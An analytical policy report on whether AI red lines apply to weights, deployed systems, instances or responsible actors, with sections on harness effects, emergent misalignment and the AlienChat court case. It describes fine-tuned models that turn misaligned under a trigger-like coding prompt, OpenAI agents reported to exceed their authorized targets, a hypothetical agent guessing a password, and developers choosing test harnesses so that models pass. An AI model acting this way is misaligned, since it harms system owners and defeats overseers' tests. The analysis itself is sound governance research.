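# What an AI red line applies to: model weights, deployed systems, individual instances or responsible actors

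## What is an AI red line, and what can it attach to?

An AI red line is a prohibition without exceptions on a particular use or behavior of artificial intelligence. Scientists and campaigners have proposed red lines against dangers they consider intolerable whatever the benefits, including help with biological weapons, attacks on power grids and hospitals, and AI systems that copy themselves out of human control. The widest appeal so far is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to give them "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers offer examples but endorse no particular line, and they leave the wording to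 scientists and diplomats.

As of December 2026, no intergovernmental agreement appears to list behaviors that an AI must never show. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl and signed by nine governments and nine companies on 9 November, covers common evaluation methods, incident reporting and accountability according to each actor's role, but lists no prohibitions. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended the same month with a two-year extension and no binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to draw up a framework for AI risks within a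 year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Uses and behaviors

The organizers of the Global Call divide their examples of red lines into uses and behaviors. The uses include handing nuclear launch authority to an AI, social scoring, mass surveillance, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The behaviors include self-replication without human authorization, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure.

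A red line can limit how people use an AI system or how the system itself behaves. To show the difference, Stuart Russell and the other contributors to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* imagine an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, working on a legitimate request. If spying through webcams would help it finish the task, a behavioral line would forbid the spying even though no human wanted any surveillance. A limit on uses would not cover this case because it constrains what people do with the tool. The contributors expect limits on uses to need penalties after misuse, and limits on behavior to need a mixture of design requirements before release and penalties afterwards.

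*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same division based on who must comply. Limits on uses bind deployers and users, so a system may be capable of tracking people in the street as long as nobody uses it to do so. Limits on behaviors apply to the system's design, so the system must refuse to track people even when a user orders it to or tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards.

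In practice, the categories of forbidden use and forbidden behavior overlap. The Global Call's organizers list impersonation of a human as a forbidden use, the World Economic Forum's contributors list it as a forbidden behavior, and the OECD article lists it as both. The Global Call's examples of forbidden behaviors all describe what an AI does, but they are worded as limits on what people do: the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents, the "deployment" of systems that help with weapons, and the "development" of systems that nobody can shut down. Those are actions a company takes, so a drafter who copies the wording has already made a choice about who answers for a breach, perhaps without noticing.

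Another difference in wording, between prohibiting a capability and prohibiting an action, matters more to an adjudicator (the court, agency or treaty body that decides whether someone crossed the line). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which senior Chinese and Western scientists meet, does both. It says that no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and help, and that no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. A laboratory could establish a breach of the first line by testing the system, with no harm to anyone. To establish a breach of the second, somebody has to show that the system took such an action.

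Red lines on cyberattacks can apply to what a system is able to do or to what it does. Under the IDAIS wording, no system should be *able* to autonomously carry out an attack that causes serious financial loss. Under the World Economic Forum wording, unauthorized access by AI systems "must not occur". A system that is capable of such an attack but has never gained unauthorized access violates only the IDAIS wording. Some governments have recently leaned towards capability. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, proposes that states explore an institution to convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

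The IDAIS scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate in advance that their systems will not cross the lines. This makes it pressing to settle what the demonstration must cover. The statement's prohibitions all concern "AI systems", yet the scientists want governments to register "AI models and training runs". Companies at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul avoided choosing between models and systems by pledging to set thresholds for severe risks "posed by a model or system".

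### Weights, systems and instances

Much of what follows depends on the difference between a model and a system. The core of a current AI model is its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the calculations to perform, together determine how the model turns an input into an output.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most draw the boundary between models and systems badly. Many official definitions derive from texts by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, which broadened "model" over successive editions until it covered much of what "system" used to mean. The 2022 edition describes a model as something that interacts with its environment. Sun and colleagues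 object that a model only produces outputs, and that the ability to act on them belongs to the system around it.

Their own operational definitions apply only to neural networks of the present kind. A **model** is the trained parameters and their architecture. A **system** is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs from an environment and sends outputs back, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. Under their test, an element belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

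| Element | Where the test puts it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inside the model | Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed after deployment |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights from later training, such as LoRA) | Inside the model | It has trained parameters and does not work alone |
| System prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) | Outside the model | It is text |
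| Retrieval database (documents that the system looks up as it works) | Outside the model; part of the system if built in | It holds data |
| Temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words) | Outside the model | It is a setting |
| Input or output filter | Depends on the filter | Some filters follow written rules, others contain trained parameters |
| User's prompt, intermediate calculations | Outside the model and the system's configuration | They exist only while the system runs |

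In the filter row, the test counts a trained filter as part of a model "in some cases", but elsewhere in the paper Sun and colleagues class output filters and guardrails as system-level components. Their rule for counting models probably resolves this inconsistency. Trained parts form a single model when they work together on one inference and none can do that work alone. A trained filter can usually do its own job alone, so it is better treated as a second model inside the same system. This matters for a red line because a developer may show that a product is safe only with its filter on, and anyone who obtains the main model's weights can run that model without the filter.

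Under these definitions, AI agents are clearly systems. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and planning steps. Stored weights do nothing on their own, so a red line that forbids some conduct can apply to them only as a claim about what they would do once someone builds them into a system. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an agent belong to the system. This is a problem for a rule on computer intrusion, because the command line an agent uses to reach its victim could count as inside or outside the system.

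Product names do not help much either, because companies often sell weights, filters and a system prompt together and call the whole bundle a model. Sun and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish "system cards" instead. If a treaty banned a "model" by its brand name, the parties would be left to argue over which parts of the bundle the ban covered.

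An **instance** is one running copy of a model with its own context and task. Thousands of instances may share the same weights, and often the same scaffold and system prompt. They differ mostly in the user's prompt and the calculations that follow from it (the last row of the table), and in whatever they have encountered during their tasks. From here on, **configuration** means the exact combination of weights, scaffold, prompts, tools and safeguards in use at a given time.

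In this report, a **developer** trains the model, a **deployer** puts a system into use, and a **host** runs the computers the system operates on. One company can fill all three roles, or a firm in one country may download weights from a developer in another and rent computers in a third. Statutes divide these roles in different ways, often under other names.

### Three questions inside one word

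Asking what a red line "attaches to" raises three questions: what has to show the forbidden behavior or property (the **unit of breach**), which person, company or state owes the duty and answers when something goes wrong (the **addressee**), and what someone must withdraw, correct or pay for (the **remedy**). These questions can have different answers. If a model misbehaves, it doesn't necessarily follow that its developer is at fault or that the model must be withdrawn.

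Courts and regulators have not worked that way. Of the disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss, the clearest concerns AlienChat, a Chinese companion app built on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the app's two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the language model and that their app only gave users access to it. The court looked instead at what they had added, including altered system prompts, safety settings and the design of the conversations. It therefore assessed the system and held the two developers criminally responsible. The maker of the underlying model was not held responsible, although the model was already capable of producing the content.

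Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly because, in its view, OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. Training data shapes a model's weights, but the order applied to the service, which returned after OpenAI added notices and ways for users to exercise their rights. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI never made clear publicly whether it had removed the personal data from the model, so if the problem was in the weights, there is no public evidence that it was fixed. Because one company supplied both the model and the service, it was at least clear whom to pursue.

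Legal remedies against one company, the facial recognition seller Clearview AI, have differed in how much of its product they restrict. Its system compares a photograph with a database of numerical face descriptions drawn from billions of images on the web. In the United States, a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database but not to the algorithm, so the company could still sell the algorithm on its own. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia held that the face descriptions were themselves biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview is not allowed to operate there.

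None of these disputes involved a red line, and privacy law explains much of the Clearview outcome. But they show that the three answers can lead to different results in ordinary legal practice, even for technology much simpler than a swarm of agents.

### A line to test the choices on

The example from here on is a hypothetical rule that **an AI must not enter a computer system without its owner's authorization.** It is close to "No breaking into computer systems", an item on the World Economic Forum's list. The contributors to that list want red lines to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but they concede that some of their candidates fall short. For instance, what counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends. Intrusion meets these criteria better because it often leaves logs, and there is usually an owner who can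 confirm or deny having given permission. Grey areas remain, such as a server whose owner forgot to close a guest account.

The rule concerns conduct, for a practical reason. A ban on the mere ability to break in would also catch the systems that security firms run against their clients' networks with the clients' consent. But the words "an AI" leave the unit open, and the rule reads differently with each candidate in their place:

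- **Weights:** a set of weights breaches the line if, connected to tools and prompts of a kind that the rule specifies, it produces unauthorized entry.
- **System:** a system breaches the line if its weights, prompts, tools and safeguards, in the combination the deployer actually runs, produce unauthorized entry.
- **Instance:** a running copy breaches the line when it enters a computer without authorization, whatever the other copies do.
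- **Company:** a company breaches the line if an AI that it developed, deployed or hosted enters a computer without authorization and the rule makes the company answerable for its part.
- **State:** a state breaches the line if its own agencies use an AI for unauthorized entry, or if it fails in a duty to stop those under its jurisdiction from doing so.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm downloads an open model, gives it a command line and a browser, and instructs 400 copies to recover missing invoices by whatever means work. One copy guesses a supplier's password and gets in. The server log may be enough for an adjudicator to decide whether that instance crossed a red line. To decide whether the system did, the adjudicator must also judge whether the behavior of one copy in 400 is enough evidence about the configuration they all shared. The firm seems the natural party to hold responsible because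 it deployed the system and wrote the reckless instruction, though the developer and the host each contributed something. The firm's government is relevant only if it owed other states some duty of supervision. Rewriting the instruction might be a sufficient remedy, unless the same weights also produce password guessing under a careful instruction. Checking this requires running the weights again with different prompts and tools.

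## How much of a behavior comes from the weights?

The weights determine how a model responds to an input, but not which input it receives or what happens to its output. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software around it then picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an agent, this software, called the scaffold, also checks whether the new text contains a command, and if so, executes it and adds the result to the model's input. The same weights can therefore lead to different behavior when someone changes the instructions, allows more steps or connects a tool. For example, a guessed password is only text in a chat window, but it can open a supplier's server if the system also has a command line.

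### Improvements from outside the base model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for increases in capability that come from neither a model's main training nor the standard training that developers add before release. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might carry less of the burden if regulators looked further downstream. However, the authors also want to keep the existing checks on models.

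Inference gain is the improvement that comes from using more computing power while the model answers, for instance by letting it reason for longer. One example is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model that performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers applied a technique that repeatedly merges candidate answers. A regulator who had classed the small model as harmless because of its size would have been right only for users who ran it with little computing power.

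Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on a model add much less than this. But a good scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and anyone who learns how it works can copy it. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, although it changes the weights and so would be part of the model under Sun and colleagues' definitions. The two papers don't really contradict each other, since Goemans and colleagues only want to know whether an improvement came from the base model. But a treaty that borrowed terms from both papers would define fine-tuning both as part of the model and as something added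 to it.

Asset gain comes from resources that the developer lacks and so cannot include in its tests, such as classified data or specialized hardware. Hypothetically, a government could give a model its own list of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, and the model might then break into computers that it had failed to enter in every earlier test. Goemans and colleagues concede that the size of such gains is very hard to estimate.

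Continual learning would change the weights after release. Current language models are largely static, because learning new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones. If researchers overcome this, an assistant that learns from its users' files could accidentally lose some of its safety training, or pick up harmful behavior from data that an attacker had planted. A test result would then be valid only for the weights as they were when tested. Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from putting models into robots and from large numbers of AI systems interacting.

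Goemans and colleagues want rules on systems, companies and cloud providers as well as on models. They argue that the capabilities within easy reach keep rising, so more people can achieve a dangerous result even if the upper limit on capability stays where it is. A critic could still object that none of this matters much because the base model sets that limit. Goemans and colleagues accept that the best models may continue to set it, and Big Sleep and similar demonstrations relied on models at or near the frontier.

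This is a fair answer when the worry is misuse, where the number of people who could do harm matters. It is less useful for a red line on conduct. Knowing a model's ceiling helps an adjudicator judge what the model could do with the best known scaffold, but the rule against intrusion concerns what a particular configuration does. A highly capable model may never break into anything in that configuration.

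### The same model in different scaffolds

One of the clearest measurements of what a scaffold can change comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must figure out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that humans needed. In September 2026 the benchmark's organizers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which is what people who run benchmarks call scaffolds. They also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model computes before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these scores:

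| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

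The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in their respective columns and come from different effort settings. When the effort setting was the same, changing the harness shifted the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 points at low effort. Astra's scores varied by 45 points across effort settings in the Standard harness but by only three in the Provider Adapter, so how much extra reasoning improves its play depends on the harness.

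TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison, repeated in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had played in the Standard harness and Astra had not. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so about 37 of the 92 points between the two scores came from changing the harness and the effort setting.

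OpenAI had already looked into Sol's poor result. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game anew at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its finding.

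In a red-line test, developers would have the opposite incentive. A developer that must show its model *cannot* break into computers would benefit from a harness that discards the record of what the model has just tried. An adjudicator would have to know which harness produced a reassuring score, and whether anyone would use that harness in practice.

How much harnesses matter in general is less clear. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where they matter enormously. In one of them, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, after allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark, the spread between models was 5.2 times as large as the spread between harnesses. Both can be right,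 because the answer depends on which models and harnesses each study compares. A study of very unequal models in similar harnesses will attribute most of the variation to the models. Changing the harness can also change how models rank. In a small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last of three models in another.

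Those benchmarks measure skill, not the conduct that a red line concerns. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Overall, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point, but the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task among several calls to the model and combines their answers.

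The averages hid large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. An adjudicator who relied on the 0.5% figure would have been badly wrong about both models. Some of the change may come from the test format rather than the models, because map-reduce strips the multiple-choice options from most of the partial questions, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions shifts measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points. None of the four benchmarks involves anything as serious as breaking into a computer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to red lines. Gringras's advice to test each configuration separately still seems sound.

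### When fine-tuning changes more than intended

Fine-tuning changes the weights and can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. In the best-known case, published in 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), such models then misbehaved in contexts unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in the training data.

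Later work confirmed the effect but made it look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of about 20% came from eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two to exclude the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both of their training runs. Stopping the training earlier usually avoided the effect with little loss of the skill the model was supposed to learn.

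The subject of the training data matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 did worse on the alignment test, although some of its questions were about harm and safety, which overlap with bad medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that after narrow fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sports, 27% to 35% of answers to questions outside the training subject were misaligned.

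The state of the model before fine-tuning also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The outcome depended partly on the model the original developer had supplied, as well as on the changes made by whoever fine-tuned it.

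The result that matters most for testing comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The tuned model looked safe on the usual questions, with fewer than 0.4% of its answers misaligned. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code. The prompt did not ask for anything harmful, but 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers even with that prompt.

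The coding prompt resembles the training data, which probably explains why it worked. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. It gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. These experiments are small and artificial, and they produced misaligned text rather than actions. But they make it hard to treat a clean test as proof that the weights are safe, because an inspector who doesn't know what was in the training data may not think of the prompt that triggers the behavior.

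### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, with an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harm lies in what the link leads to, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer could only prevent its model from ever writing a phishing email by making it refuse to write any emails.

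Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation, where an attacker can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They conclude that defenses against such misuse belong mostly outside the model, in places like email scanners. They suspect that the view of safety as a property of models survives because it would be convenient if true. A company would then be liable only when its model's guarantees failed. The court in the AlienChat case reached its verdict without assuming that safety is a property of models.

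Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either option do not help. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Cullen addresses where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with whether a model has enough information to recognize misuse. They never claimed that training models to refuse is useless, and they said their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that involve no misuse.

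Sexual images of children are forbidden whoever asks for them and whatever the purpose. If a model produces one, the adjudicator needs no further facts about the user, so this behavior fits Cullen's position, and Narayanan and Kapoor list it as an exception to their own. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented.

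Many proposed red lines forbid an action only when it lacks permission, such as self-replication without human approval or access without authorization. A security tester and an intruder may type the same command, but only the tester has an agreement with the server's owner. Examining the weights could not reveal whether that agreement exists, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies in full to the rule against unauthorized access.

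But an agent often has more information than a model asked to write an email. Its instructions may list the machines it is allowed to touch, and whether it keeps to that list can depend on how its developer trained it. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the result is evidence of better weights only if Astra also ran without those safeguards.

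Whether a model respects a *stated* limit may therefore depend partly on the model, even though permission is a fact about the outside world. A perfect score on OpenAI's test would not show how a model behaves under an instruction like the bookkeeping firm's, which set no limit.

### Dividing the behavior between weights and tools

If the weights and the tools both contribute to a behavior, it is tempting to ask for percentages. A simple example shows what such percentages would mean. Suppose that investigators give two models a set of tasks where getting past somebody's login would be a shortcut. They count how often each model attempts it, in text when it has no tools and through a command line when it does. The rates are invented:

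| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1% | 2% |
| Model A | 1% | 30% |

Model A with tools attempts the intrusion 29 percentage points more often than model B without them. To divide those 29 points between the weights and the tools, an investigator can start from model B without tools and change one thing at a time. Swapping in model A's weights first leaves the rate at 1%, and connecting the tools then adds all 29 points. If the tools are connected first, they add 1 point, and swapping in model A's weights adds the other 28.

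Depending on the order, the weights account for 0 points or 28, and the tools for 29 points or 1. Averaging over both orders assigns (0 + 28) / 2 = 14 points to the weights and (29 + 1) / 2 = 15 points to the tools. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players have earned together. It is attractive partly because the shares add up to the whole and neither factor gains an advantage from coming first.

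Still, the figure of 14 points for the weights depends on a choice about how to divide credit. Model A's weights add nothing to the rate on their own, and the tools add 1 point on their own. The other 28 points appear only when model A has the tools. The averaging rule splits them in half because someone decided to treat both factors alike, and no further experiment on the two models could show that an even split is correct and a 70–30 split is wrong.

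Other rules in use divide things differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in test scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. It defines the "harness share" as the harness part plus the whole interaction. Applied to the four invented rates, with no variation between runs, this method gives about 32% to the model, 36% to the harness and 32% to the interaction, so the tools would be responsible for 68% of the variation. If the definition had added the interaction to the model's part instead, the weights would be responsible for 64%.

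The split between weights and tools also depends on the unit of measurement. If an investigator describes the change as a thirtyfold increase in the rate instead of a rise of 29 points, averaging over both orders assigns about 40% of the increase to the weights and 60% to the tools, compared with 48% and 52% before. The split depends on the comparison model too. If model B were replaced by a third model that also went from 1% to 30% when it got tools, model A's weights would account for none of the increase, even though model A had not changed.

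The experiment with the coding prompt had much the same structure as the invented table. The prompt had no effect on the original GPT-4o, and the fine-tuning alone produced misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the two together produced them 22.3% of the time. As in the invented case, there is no good answer to whether the prompt or the fine-tuning was responsible for most of that misalignment.

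The four rates are more useful to an adjudicator than any division of them into shares of blame. Taking the tools away from model A would lower its rate from 30% to 1%, and replacing it with model B while keeping the tools would lower the rate to 2%, so either remedy would remove nearly all of the behavior. These reductions are predictions of what each remedy would achieve, and investigators can check them by running the systems again. They cannot be shares of blame, because they add up to 57 points, almost twice the 29 points in dispute.

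## What must be proved against the weights, and what against the deployed system?

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent has guessed the supplier's password, and the supplier complains to an adjudicator. Neither weights nor software can stand trial, but the supplier could make allegations about both. It could allege that the open model the firm downloaded will break into computers when somebody gives it the means, which is a claim about the weights. It could also allege that the firm's own setup, with its reckless instruction and its command line, broke into this particular server, which is a claim about the deployed system. Either claim can be true when the other is false, and evidence for one may be useless for the other.

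### The two charges

A configuration (*w*, *a*) consists of the weights, *w*, and everything around them, *a*: the scaffold, prompts, tools, settings and safeguards. *A* is the set of additions that the rule allows testers to try.

- **Against the weights:** for at least one *a* in *A*, the configuration (*w*, *a*) produces the forbidden behavior.
- **Against the system:** the configuration (*w*, *a*₀) that the deployer was running at a given time produced the forbidden behavior at that time.

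The charge against the weights concerns what they would do under conditions that may never have existed outside a laboratory. A single failure in testing proves it. To disprove it, someone would have to try every member of *A*, which is impractical once *A* includes prompts, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. The rule therefore also needs a limit on testing effort, such as a number of runs or a number of hours for a team of specialists. If the team reaches the limit without finding a failure, the adjudicator can only record that nobody has proved the charge. Much can depend on trying the right prompt. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, looked safe until someone asked for answers in the form of Python code.

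The charge against the system concerns an event, so it depends on records.

| | Against the weights | Against the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| What the accuser must show | The behavior in a test, with permitted additions | The behavior in use, with the additions running at the time |
| Evidence | Access to the weights; the list of permitted additions; the limit on effort; a test that others can repeat | The versions of the weights, prompts, tools, filters and settings at the time; logs that connect the act to them |
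| Who usually has it | The developer, or anybody if the weights are public | The deployer and the host |
| Likely defense | The additions did the work, or were not on the list | The configuration was different, or somebody else caused the act |
| What remains open if the charge fails | A better test might succeed | The same system might do it tomorrow |

Evidence for both charges can be hard to get. When a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders can reach them only through its service, which may include filters and a hidden system prompt. They are then testing a system, and a clean result may be due to the filter. To prove anything about the weights themselves, they need the developer's cooperation or an order that compels it. Evidence about a deployed system is hard to get because its configuration can change quickly. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, and unless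 somebody kept the old one, nobody can show what was running when the agent got in.

### Charging the weights

Anyone who has published weights can copy them without limit, rename them, put a new interface around them and sell the result as a new product. The developer can take down its download page but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If the adjudicator bans the bookkeeping firm's agent, every other firm that downloaded the model can still build the same agent.

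A finding against model weights is most useful before they are published, when the systems that other people will build around them don't exist yet. An adjudicator then has no deployment records to examine, so a charge against the weights may be the only one available.

One objection is that almost any capable model fails if testers are allowed to add enough to it. A model that programs well will probably get into some badly protected server if it has a command line, a list of known flaws and instructions to exploit them. In the extreme case, a tester could add an ordinary password-cracking program that the model only has to start. Every model that can type a command would then breach the red line, so the rule would effectively ban useful models.

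In reply, drafters can list the permitted additions in the rule. For unauthorized access, the list might include a command line, a browser, any scaffold published before a certain date, and tasks in which a break-in would be a shortcut. It might exclude ready-made attack programs. Whether it should also exclude direct orders to break in depends on what the drafters fear, because a test without such orders covers only models that break in on their own initiative. Allowing the orders extends the test to models that obey them, which seems more relevant to published weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can give any order. For the same reason, testers of published weights should be free to switch off the filters. A shorter list is easier to defend while the weights stay on the developer's own servers and have not been stolen.

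As a control, testers can also repeat a successful break-in with a much weaker model and the same additions. If the weaker model gets in too, the additions were probably sufficient, and the test provides little evidence about the weights in question.

A list of test conditions has weaknesses. A developer that knows the list in advance can train its model to behave well under exactly those conditions. The list also goes out of date, because it can't include a scaffold published a month after the test, which people can still use with the weights in circulation. A clean result therefore needs a date, and people should trust it less as tools improve.

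### Charging the system

A charge against the deployed system avoids most of this difficulty, because the deployer has already chosen what to add to the weights, so nobody has to decide which additions are fair. Such a charge also suits a rule that depends on permission, because a laboratory test can only simulate an owner's consent.

The weakness is that another company can use the same weights in a new product. If the bookkeeping firm shuts down its agent, a competitor can download the model and write an equally reckless instruction, and the adjudicator has to start again with new logs and a new defendant.

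One partial answer is to describe the forbidden configuration by what it does instead of by its name, so that a deployer cannot escape an order by relaunching the product. China's Supreme People's Court did something similar in its first set of rules on AI disputes, issued in September 2026. *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (Chang Tsi & Partners, 2026) explains that a generative system has no fixed item of content to delete, so the provider must instead stop the generation and block the prompts that lead to it. Such an order would cover a second version of the provider's own product, but not a competitor with the same weights.

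The other answer is deterrence, which depends on deployers hearing about earlier cases and taking them seriously. China has now prosecuted enough AI services to test this to some extent.

### AlienChat

AlienChat, the companion app whose two developers went to prison over its sexual content, let users chat with characters that they or other users had invented. The developers started work in May 2023, connected the app to an overseas language model and released it in June. By April 2024, when user complaints led to the developers' arrest, it had more than 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000), according to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

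The evidence at the first trial, in Shanghai's Xuhui district, concerned what the developers had built around the model. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the system prompts, which told the model that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers checked characters' background stories but not users' messages or the model's replies. They drew in more users partly by ranking popular characters and rewarding their creators. They had also skipped the security assessment and filing that Chinese rules require.

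To show what the system had produced, the police drew a random sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users. Examiners classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene, according to the newspaper report 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene segment. The court therefore had evidence for both parts of a charge against a system, its configuration and its output.

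The developers rewrote the prompts repeatedly while the app was running, so the chats probably came from several configurations. Press accounts of the judgment mention no attempt to match each chat with the prompt in force at the time. This hardly mattered in the trial, because the two defendants were responsible for every version, but it would matter if an adjudicator had to decide *which* configuration crossed a red line, for instance because the developers claimed to have fixed the problem halfway through.

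The district court relied on two arguments about causation. According to Cao, it cited evidence that the model would not have continuously generated obscene content without the repeated changes to the prompts. This is a but-for test, which asks whether the result would still have occurred without the defendants' contribution. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reports in *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* that the court also held that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable and that the developers had substantive control over it.

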